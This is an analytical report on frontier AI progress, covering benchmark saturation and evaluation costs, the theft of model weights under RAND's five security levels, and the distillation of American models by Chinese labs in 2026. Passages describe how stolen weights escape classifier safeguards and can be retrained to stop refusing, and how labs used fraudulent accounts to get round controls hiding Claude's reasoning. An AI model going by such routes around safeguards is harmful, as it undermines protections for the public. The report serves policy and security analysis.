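Models kept improving after they had saturated older benchmarks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Anthropic may have trained for some of these tests, but that is unlikely to explain all of the improvement across areas as different as coding and robotics.

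This rules out the claim that progress stops once benchmarks are saturated. Saturation may still have slowed progress, since nobody knows how quickly the companies would have improved their models with better tests.

FrontierMath Tier 4 can hardly help a developer choose between two versions of a model any more, because a better model could solve only one more problem than Astra. But a public benchmark is only one of several possible signals. TheZvi's *AI #197* reports that in December 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, must have a lower limit, but it doesn't depend on a fixed number of questions that a model could finish solving. Large companies probably have private tests as well.

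Saturation is a bigger problem for tasks used in training than for those used only to measure models. Once a model reliably solves every task in an RL environment, its developer has to find harder ones with reliable graders. In mathematics and programming, this mostly takes money. In fields where experts disagree about what a good answer is, the developer may have neither a private test nor a grader, and the lack of evaluations probably holds models back.

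When benchmarks saturate, people outside the companies are the first to lose track of progress. A university or regulator usually has no private tests and no access to training losses, so it can't tell whether this year's models are slightly or vastly better than last year's. Public tests can still be useful if they measure something other than performance on hard questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam asks simple questions repeatedly, with slight changes in wording (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get it right five times in a row only 59% of the time, a weakness that an ordinary score of 90% doesn't show.

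### What harder tests cost

Harder tests are expensive to build and to run. To set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid each $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed. If each person came once, the session fees alone were about $57,500. Running GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on both harnesses cost about $359,000. The system that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 cost $0.20 per puzzle.

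The work of building benchmarks also has to be repeated. ARC Prize opened its ARC-AGI-2 competition in March 2025, launched ARC-AGI-3 a year later and, according to Faisal, aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. For FrontierMath, expert time is the scarce resource, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days. Even with this level of care, two fifths of the problems needed fixing.

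Benchmark designers can avoid writing answer keys by using problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Models can't have memorised the answers because none exist yet, and the computer check means that graders don't have to judge whether an argument is convincing. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, these problems had already become an informal yardstick for AI mathematics, and the benchmark is meant to make the comparison more rigorous.

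Testing one model on all 68 problems costs up to $20,400, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of them (3%), although it had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. Nobody knows how hard the other 66 are, so the next model could be much better at mathematics and still not solve a third problem.

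## What would a rival gain from stolen weights?

A rival that stole a leading model's weights could use the model's capabilities immediately, without paying to develop them. A lab that already trains good models would probably keep this advantage for between a few months and a year, until its own models caught up with the copy. In the known cases of leaked or published weights, nobody has used another company's model to overtake the frontier. That could change if models come to do most AI research, because a stolen model could then help build its successor.

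### Why RAND puts weights first

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 security and AI experts, makes the best-known case for guarding weights. It argues that copying a model is far easier than reproducing it, because the weights already embody the data, compute and methods behind them. To use a stolen copy, a rival needs only hardware and knowledge of the architecture (the layout of the network), which it may be able to infer from the weights.

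Running a model costs far less than training one. According to RAND's figures, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. A thief could therefore generate at least 15.6 trillion tokens for $78 million, slightly more text than Meta used to train Llama 3.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file", which holds the model's weights. He worried less about losing intellectual property than about the technology reaching someone who would misuse it. A weapon-maker and a commercial competitor want different things from a stolen model, and much of the disagreement about weight security comes from people making different assumptions about who the thief would be.

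### The five security levels and where companies stand

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the site. An attacker's chances depend heavily on its resources. RAND estimates that, against a target with only basic security, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance.

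RAND sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
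| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The hardware limits at SL4 rely on weights being far larger than the text a model sends to users. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the machines that hold them can send out only one megabyte a second. That rate is enough for 25,000 simultaneous conversations at ten tokens a second, but copying the weights would take 23 days. A company with millions of simultaneous users would need a higher limit, which would also make theft faster. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

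The experts disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. Reuters said in a story carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as telling the Financial Times that neither fully meets SL3.

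Anthropic's statements are broadly consistent with this. Its February 2026 risk report said that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its most capable models, but excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard for these models in May 2025, from excluding only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised to excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. According to Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in August 2026 that its defences were insufficient against these attackers, but said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

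A company at SL3 should be able to resist a commercial rival acting alone, because that level covers industrial espionage. It would be much less secure against a rival helped by a capable intelligence agency. Rosen says better protection would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow research, as Brundage warned.

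### What a thief gets and still lacks

A thief would get the model without many of its safeguards, because they are separate from the weights. For its more capable models, Anthropic uses classifiers that check prompts and answers for dangerous biological and chemical information. It also vets the customers who can use its models without these checks, and pays people to report ways around the classifiers. None of these measures would prevent misuse of a copy running on the thief's computers. The copy would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief could train it further to stop refusing.

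One of Anthropic's experiments suggests how much unguarded access to a model might help an attacker. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, though every participant made critical errors. The experiment probably overstates how much stealing the weights would help, because the control group had no AI model from Anthropic, while a real attacker could download an open-weight model.

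A similar dispute followed Anthropic's decision in 2026 to limit the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos could, and cites research by the security firm AISLE on several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that every theft would be a disaster. But such tests may understate what the stronger model adds, because finding a flaw that someone else has described is easier than finding it first.

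A stolen model is also a starting point for further training. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's pre-trained weights, a rival that stole those weights in 2024 would have had the base for 18 months of improvements. But it would have had to find the tasks, graders and methods behind those improvements itself. It would also have had to locate the pre-trained weights, because the servers that answer customers hold a finished model and don't need the pre-trained version.

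As with Olmo 3, stolen weights come without the training data or evaluations. A thief would also lack the software that coordinates thousands of chips and the staff who know how to use it. Criminals and spies pursue some of these assets separately. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over files on the company's AI chips and training infrastructure, not its weights.

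Running a stolen model is cheap for a few users but expensive for a mass market. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At four tokens for every three words and $0.005 per thousand tokens, that output would cost about $240 million a year, about three times what training GPT-4 reportedly cost. A company selling access to a stolen model would also have to conceal where it came from. Stolen weights are therefore more useful to a government or criminal group with a few important tasks than to a company trying to win a large share of the market.

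### How quickly a stolen copy loses its lead

Stolen weights are most useful to a rival whose own models are far behind. The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how much the rival could gain. This estimate applies directly to labs that publish their weights, and also to a thief who trains no models, because such a thief could already download the best open one for free.

The published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a larger scale than the formula described earlier, with GPT-4 at about 122 points and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improve by 0.55 a year on the formula's scale, which is about 15 points on the ECI. On public benchmarks, open-weight models are roughly four to six months behind the best closed ones. With a four-month lag, an open-model lab would gain 15 × 4/12, or 5 points, from the weights of the best released model, which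 is about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

The lead shrinks from the day of the theft, because the copy stays the same while the lab's own models improve. Suppose these models improve at the same rate as the frontier. After t months, the copy's lead over them is

r × (L − t)

where r is 1.25 points a month and L is the lab's original lag in months. With a lag of four months, the lead falls to 2.5 points after two months and disappears after four. Adding up the lead over the whole period gives r × L²/2, or 10 point-months, where one point-month is a one-point lead for one month.

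Open-weight models trail the frontier by about 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, where outsiders cannot see the questions. The table uses the middle of that range and also covers the case where the stolen model is unreleased and three months ahead of anything on the market.

| Lab's own lag | Stolen model | Lead at first | Time until the lead is gone | Total lead, in point-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
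| 4 months | Best released | 5 points | 4 months | 10 |
| 4 months | Unreleased | 8.75 points | 7 months | 31 |
| 9 months | Best released | 11.25 points | 9 months | 51 |
| 9 months | Unreleased | 15 points | 12 months | 90 |

A lab that is twice as far behind gains four times as much in total, because the stolen model's advantage over its own models starts twice as large and lasts twice as long. A lab close to the frontier also loses a larger share of its gain to any delay. If it takes a month to get the copy running, a lab four months behind loses 44% of the total, while a lab nine months behind loses 21%. A rival already at the frontier gains almost nothing on average, though it might still want a model that is better than its own at a particular skill, such as coding.

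The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers have fewer chances to prepare for them. The gap on real work may be even larger, since the leading closed-model companies have more customers and may concentrate less on benchmarks. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret. These companies sometimes run the models badly, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

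The three-month head start is only an illustration, but companies do keep models stronger than those they have announced. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. The company told Axios that this was one of many exploratory versions it did not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A thief who took such a model would have something no customer could buy, and outsiders could not easily estimate its value.

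The calculation also assumes steady progress, while real progress comes in jumps. In an analysis from about October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were three months behind on average but about 7 points lower. At a steady 15 points a year, a three-month lag would mean a gap of less than 4 points. The gap was larger probably because a new model can raise the frontier by several points in a day. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 scored 140.6 in December 2024, almost 4 points more than the previous best, set by o1-mini in September. An open model that scored 137 the day after o1's release would have been only one day behind, because the frontier passed 137 when o1 came out, but it would have scored more than 3 points below o1. A thief therefore gains most by stealing a model soon after a large jump.

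Judging by Epoch AI's scores, a stolen copy of the GPT-4 version that OpenAI released in June 2023 would have been no better overall than a free model a year later. That version scored 122.1. Gemma 2 27B, whose weights Google published a year after that release, scored 122.9 and had taken about a tenth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. It was also fairly cheap to run, because its 27 billion weights take up only 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek's updated R1, another open-weight model, came within a point of o1 just over five months after o1's release.

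A stolen model's ageing matters less to a thief who needs it only briefly. In December 2026, America's National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Intelligence services may already be storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). If a stolen model could help them break the encryption, the release of a better model a few months later would not make those messages secret again. Brief access could therefore do lasting harm, though it is not public whether any model's weights would allow a thief to repeat the companies' discoveries.

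### What happened when others had the weights

RAND counts one clear publicly known leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. These appear to be Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, and a Mistral model that leaked in early 2024. Other thefts may have stayed secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

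The leak of LLaMA's weights did not produce a new leader. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, so outsiders soon had a newer model. Over the following year, the highest scores in Epoch AI's data came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own models. But LLaMA was a weak test of what stolen weights can do, because it was already behind GPT-4.

Meta provided a stronger test in July 2024 when it published Llama 3.1 405B. The model scored 128.1 on the ECI, 2 points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time. Anyone with enough hardware could now start from weights close to the frontier. If having such weights were enough to take the lead, one of the many organisations that downloaded them should have had a good chance. Instead, OpenAI reached 136.8 with o1-mini in September and 140.6 with o1 in December. DeepSeek's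 V3, an open-weight model trained from scratch, scored 132.3 that same December.

DeepSeek's next model, R1, shows what a capable lab can add to weights it already has. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the version released in May 2025 scored 139.6, a gain of 7.3 points. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 18% more training compute than V3. This result required good weights, but also the training methods and tasks that turned V3 into a reasoning model. Open-weight models were closest to the closed frontier around R1's release in January 2025. The gap then grew, even though anyone could download R1.

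These cases suggest that copying weights is not enough to overtake their owner, but they are less informative about a theft from today's frontier. The labs with the most skill and compute had little use for Llama because their own models were about as good, while a skilled lab nine months behind would gain much more from a stolen frontier model. The lab would start level with the owner and could take the lead by improving the copy faster than the owner improved the original. To do that, it would need better training data or methods, more compute, or an owner that had slowed down.

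Published weights are also easier to use than stolen ones. Developers usually release instructions with the weights, and many people share software and advice for running them. A thief would have to work in secret and might not know exactly how the owner's systems run the model. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that changing only the software around a model can change its score enormously.

### If models can do the research themselves

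If models can do AI research, a thief can use stolen weights both as a finished product and as labour for building the next model. The thief would keep any better methods and datasets that the stolen model helped create, even after newer models overtook it.

Some evidence suggests that it is becoming realistic for a rival to automate research and development with a stolen model. Axios reports that Anthropic sees signs that its models' ability to do this work automatically is accelerating. The company considers this both a way to speed up technical progress and a danger in the wrong hands. But this is a developer's assessment of its own models, and it does not measure how much faster a rival would progress with a stolen model than with the one it already has.

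How much a rival gains from a faster stolen model depends on the share of its research that models can do. Suppose models can do half of the work, and the rival's own model does that half five times as fast as people. The research then takes 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6, of the original time. If a stolen model does the same half ten times as fast as people, the research takes 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 0.55. Doubling the model's speed makes the rival only 9% faster overall, because people still have to do the other half.

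If models can instead do 95% of the work, the lab needs 0.05 + 0.95/5, or 0.24, of the original time with its own model and 0.145 with the stolen one, so the theft makes it about 66% faster. At a normal pace of 15 ECI points a year, working 66% faster for four months is worth more than 3 points, while the 9% increase when models do half the work is worth less than half a point. Weights are therefore a major source of progress when models can do nearly all of the research, and a much smaller one when they can do half.

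Both calculations assume that the lab has enough compute. Human and AI researchers both need compute to test their ideas, and AI researchers also need it to run. Experiments, synthetic data and other research already took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent on research compute at a yearly rate of about $370 million, while OpenAI spent roughly $9.5 billion that year. Even if Z.ai had stolen a model that could do research, it could have run far fewer experiments than OpenAI.

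In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that companies and governments should improve security before high-risk models exist. He fears that China could develop artificial general intelligence before the United States, partly through espionage or sabotage, and gain military and economic superiority. He does not show that a stolen model would be enough to put China ahead. His argument about timing is stronger, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. If a company began this work only after its models could do most AI research, they would be exposed when a rival had the most to gain from stealing them.

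### Is it pointless to protect weights?

The case against protecting weights relies on their short life and the spread of open alternatives. Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, compares weights to the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal conditions, but many programmers ignored these and shared copies privately. Around 1995, Linux became a credible free replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix eventually disappeared.

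Muffett concludes that a company stays ahead by sharing its work widely and improving it faster than anyone else, and that secrecy and regulation only create a false sense of safety. He points out that less than two years after LLaMA leaked, people were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers for fun. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, similarly told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was too late to control weights because people already knew how to train models.

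The comparison supports part of Muffett's conclusion. Unix lost its commercial advantage to a substitute that other people had written, and closed models may lose theirs to open-weight ones in the same way. Better security would not prevent that. But a programmer can learn from source code how a system works and how to change it, while weights reveal much less about how to build a better model. Leaked source code is therefore more like leaked training methods than leaked weights.

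The timing of the Unix example also weakens Muffett's case. He says the restrictions lasted about 20 years before Linux replaced Unix. A company only needs to protect a model until equally capable models are freely available, which has recently taken months. Temporary protection can be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix security flaws or replace vulnerable encryption.

Muffett focuses mainly on technological leadership and says little about the people a stolen model might harm. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told VentureBeat that when traditional open-source software caused harm, the victims were usually the people who had installed it. With AI models, the victims are more likely to be other people, such as those whose identities are stolen using faked images or voices. An open strategy might keep a company ahead of its competitors but also give a criminal a dangerous model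 several months sooner.

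## How much capability can be copied from a model's outputs?

A developer can copy many of a model's skills by training another model on its answers. The copy costs little to make and can be very good at particular tasks, but it tends to be weaker at others. Copying probably can't make up for a large shortage of compute. American companies and government agencies say that Chinese labs copied American models this way on an enormous scale in 2026. People dispute how much this helped the labs, because no lab has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the copied answers.

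### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Distillation starts with prompts that call for the skill the developer wants, such as several thousand bug reports. The developer sends each prompt to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the reply. It then throws out bad replies, such as proposed fixes that fail a program's tests. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved replies one token at a time. This last step works like pre-training, with the teacher's text in place of web pages.

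How much the student learns from each token depends on what its developer can see. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Someone with the teacher's weights can read all three numbers and adjust the student to minimise

−(0.7 log q₁ + 0.2 log q₂ + 0.1 log q₃)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the student's own probabilities for the three words. This expression is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A customer usually sees only the word that the teacher picked. If that was the second word, the student minimises −log q₂, which makes the second word more likely but carries no information about how the teacher rated the other two.

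Over many samples, the two methods have the same target, because the teacher outputs each word as often as its probability implies. But text is a much noisier signal. To measure the 10% probability with a standard error of one percentage point, a customer would need 900 samples of the next word after the same text, since √(0.1 × 0.9 / 900) = 0.01.

Distillation originally meant training a model to match a teacher model's probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that this isn't possible with models that companies sell through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model from a program), because the API doesn't give customers the probabilities they would need. What people now call distillation is mostly training on synthetic text from someone else's model.

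Companies also hide or summarise the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for distillers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the transcript contains every step that led to it. Someone with the model's weights can read all of its reasoning.

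Labs can use a teacher's outputs for more than imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used Claude as the grader in reinforcement learning, having it score answers against rubrics. A lab can also ask the teacher to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. This gives the lab a cheap substitute for some of the tasks and rubrics that frontier labs pay experts to write. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly mundane work of this sort, in which a lab uses many tokens to clean and improve data it already has.

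### How much a student learns

DeepSeek tested distillation openly by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on transcripts from its reasoning model R1. Anson Ho gives the results in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
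| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student's AIME score is 91% of R1's, and the smallest student's is 36%. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the smallest student scores only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. MATH is too easy for most of the students, so their scores on it differ little. The 32-billion-weight student has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion weights, but the two models do a similar amount of arithmetic per token because R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token.

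The copying itself took very little compute. Ho estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of text. Training the largest student, which has 32 billion parameters, on that text once takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. This excludes the pre-training that gave the Qwen models their general knowledge, without which they would have learned far less from the transcripts.

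Ho compared distilled models with ordinary models that reach the same scores. The ordinary models needed several times as much pre-training compute to match them on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. Because the results vary so much between tests, he distrusts them and looked for evidence about broader abilities.

Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with many other techniques, so Ho treats the factor of 6 as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. His other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, could plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, a lead of about 42 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. Ho acknowledges that the minis do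 much worse on some other benchmarks, and that reductions in tokens or weights don't necessarily reduce compute by the same factor.

From this patchy evidence, he tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab approach the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute. That is a big reduction, but leading American companies have a bigger compute advantage. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of 4, it would shrink a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold. Frontier training compute grows about 5x a year, so the gap would fall from about 17 months of growth to about seven.

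Ho thinks distillation is the most convincing explanation for how labs with little compute keep up, because it helps them more than it helps the leaders. A leader has no stronger rival to copy, although it can distil its own unreleased models. Better training methods, by contrast, save compute for everyone who learns of them, so they don't narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

### Where copying falls short

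Even a large student may learn a narrow version of the teacher's abilities. Ho warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's mini models are often poor at recalling facts. The choice of prompts also matters, because a student trained only on answers about code gets few examples of anything else.

Imitation also leaves a student without practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose the teacher always opens the right file first when it fixes a bug. The student's training data then contains no example of what to do after opening the wrong one, which a weaker model will often do. Reinforcement learning provides this practice. Lambert stresses that another model's text can't replace the student's own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the compute. A lab that distils still needs compute and environments for reinforcement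 learning.

Using the outputs well also takes skill. According to Lambert, researchers have often found that text from a particular teacher model unexpectedly made the student model worse. Training also takes longer than collecting text. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. But a lab then has to train its own model, which Ho suggests might take three months, and frontier models keep improving in the meantime.

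A distilled model can overtake its teacher. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic, where a version of the mid-sized Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Claude Opus, largely, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Distillation alone brings a student towards its teacher's level, but a developer can add better data, checks on the answers and its own reinforcement learning. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, therefore went too far in September 2026 when he said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Still, a lab with a tenth of the compute will find those additions hard to make.

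### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways to collect its models' outputs despite OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and its reply. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude in this way.

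Anthropic reported much larger numbers on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five of them, which total about 190 million exchanges.

| Lab | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
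| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | not given | – |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The rise from 16 million to 190 million also reflects the addition of Alibaba and perhaps better detection. An earlier figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, overlaps with the September count, so the two can't be added.

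Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning on software engineering and other long tasks to train three generations of Qwen models, and had Claude help build RL environments and its internal software for developing models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, Moonshot obtained a stronger model's answers to real users' prompts, which are better training material than answers to invented prompts. Anthropic also says that several labs disguised their identities and got around controls that conceal Claude's reasoning.

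Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also describe DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

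The agencies infer that distillation is the core, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence of its effect, because a lab can collect a huge amount of text and gain little from it. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3, so the agencies may have meant a later version. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models and says most of the requests Moonshot passed on went to Opus.

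### How China replied

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that American companies have themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also accused Washington of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

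The accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, so the public reply has come from the government.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic bars Chinese companies from Claude. The ministry's reply doesn't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

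Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, an American policy group that favours stronger defences, labels them as allegations by the provider. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips, which it says these findings justify.

### Is distillation what keeps Chinese labs close?

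Lambert doubted in February that distillation was a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, barely enough for a serious experiment, to have a negligible effect on its next model. But he estimated that the other two labs, mostly MiniMax, had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's set of worked examples contained about 20 billion tokens.

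The September figures weaken the part of his argument that depends on volume. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times its February total. At Lambert's token counts per exchange, 190 million exchanges would total 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens, though their actual length is unknown. Labs also used some of the exchanges for other purposes. Zhipu, for example, used some to clean text it had already collected.

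Lambert's other reasons still hold. Chinese labs' published research shows that they are good at reinforcement learning, which they have to do themselves. They also have skilled researchers and buy some of the same training environments as American labs. He thinks distillation appeals to them mainly because they can't get enough chips. A lab that has money but too few chips can pay for an API, and the teacher model's owner then does part of the computing.

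Benchmark trends don't settle the question. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's capabilities index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies say the campaigns continued throughout that period. This counts against the idea that distillation determines how close Chinese labs get, but the gap might have widened even more without it. SCSP cautions that such data can't separate Chinese engineering from copied capability.

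Distillation probably speeds up post-training substantially, particularly in areas such as coding agents where Claude was unusually strong and the labs had little data of their own. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published the evidence about the labs' training needed to call distillation the core of their strategy.

### What a company gives away when it sells access

A company that guards its weights but sells access to the model still reveals part of what the weights contain. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second would stretch the theft of a 2-terabyte model to 23 days, but it does little to stop someone who wants only the model's text. The 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 take up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes each, so someone could copy them in about four and a half hours at that rate.

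Stolen weights are still worth much more than collected outputs. A thief can generate as many answers as its hardware allows, with all the reasoning and token probabilities, and the owner can't cut off access. A distiller has to pay for each answer, can lose its accounts at any time, and usually ends up with a student model that is worse than the teacher. It does gain a dataset that it can filter, mix with other data and reuse for its next model.

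Distillation also copies capability without the owner's safeguards. In experiments, Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. The company attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. Filtering dangerous topics out of a model's answers would therefore give only partial protection.

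### What defences have achieved

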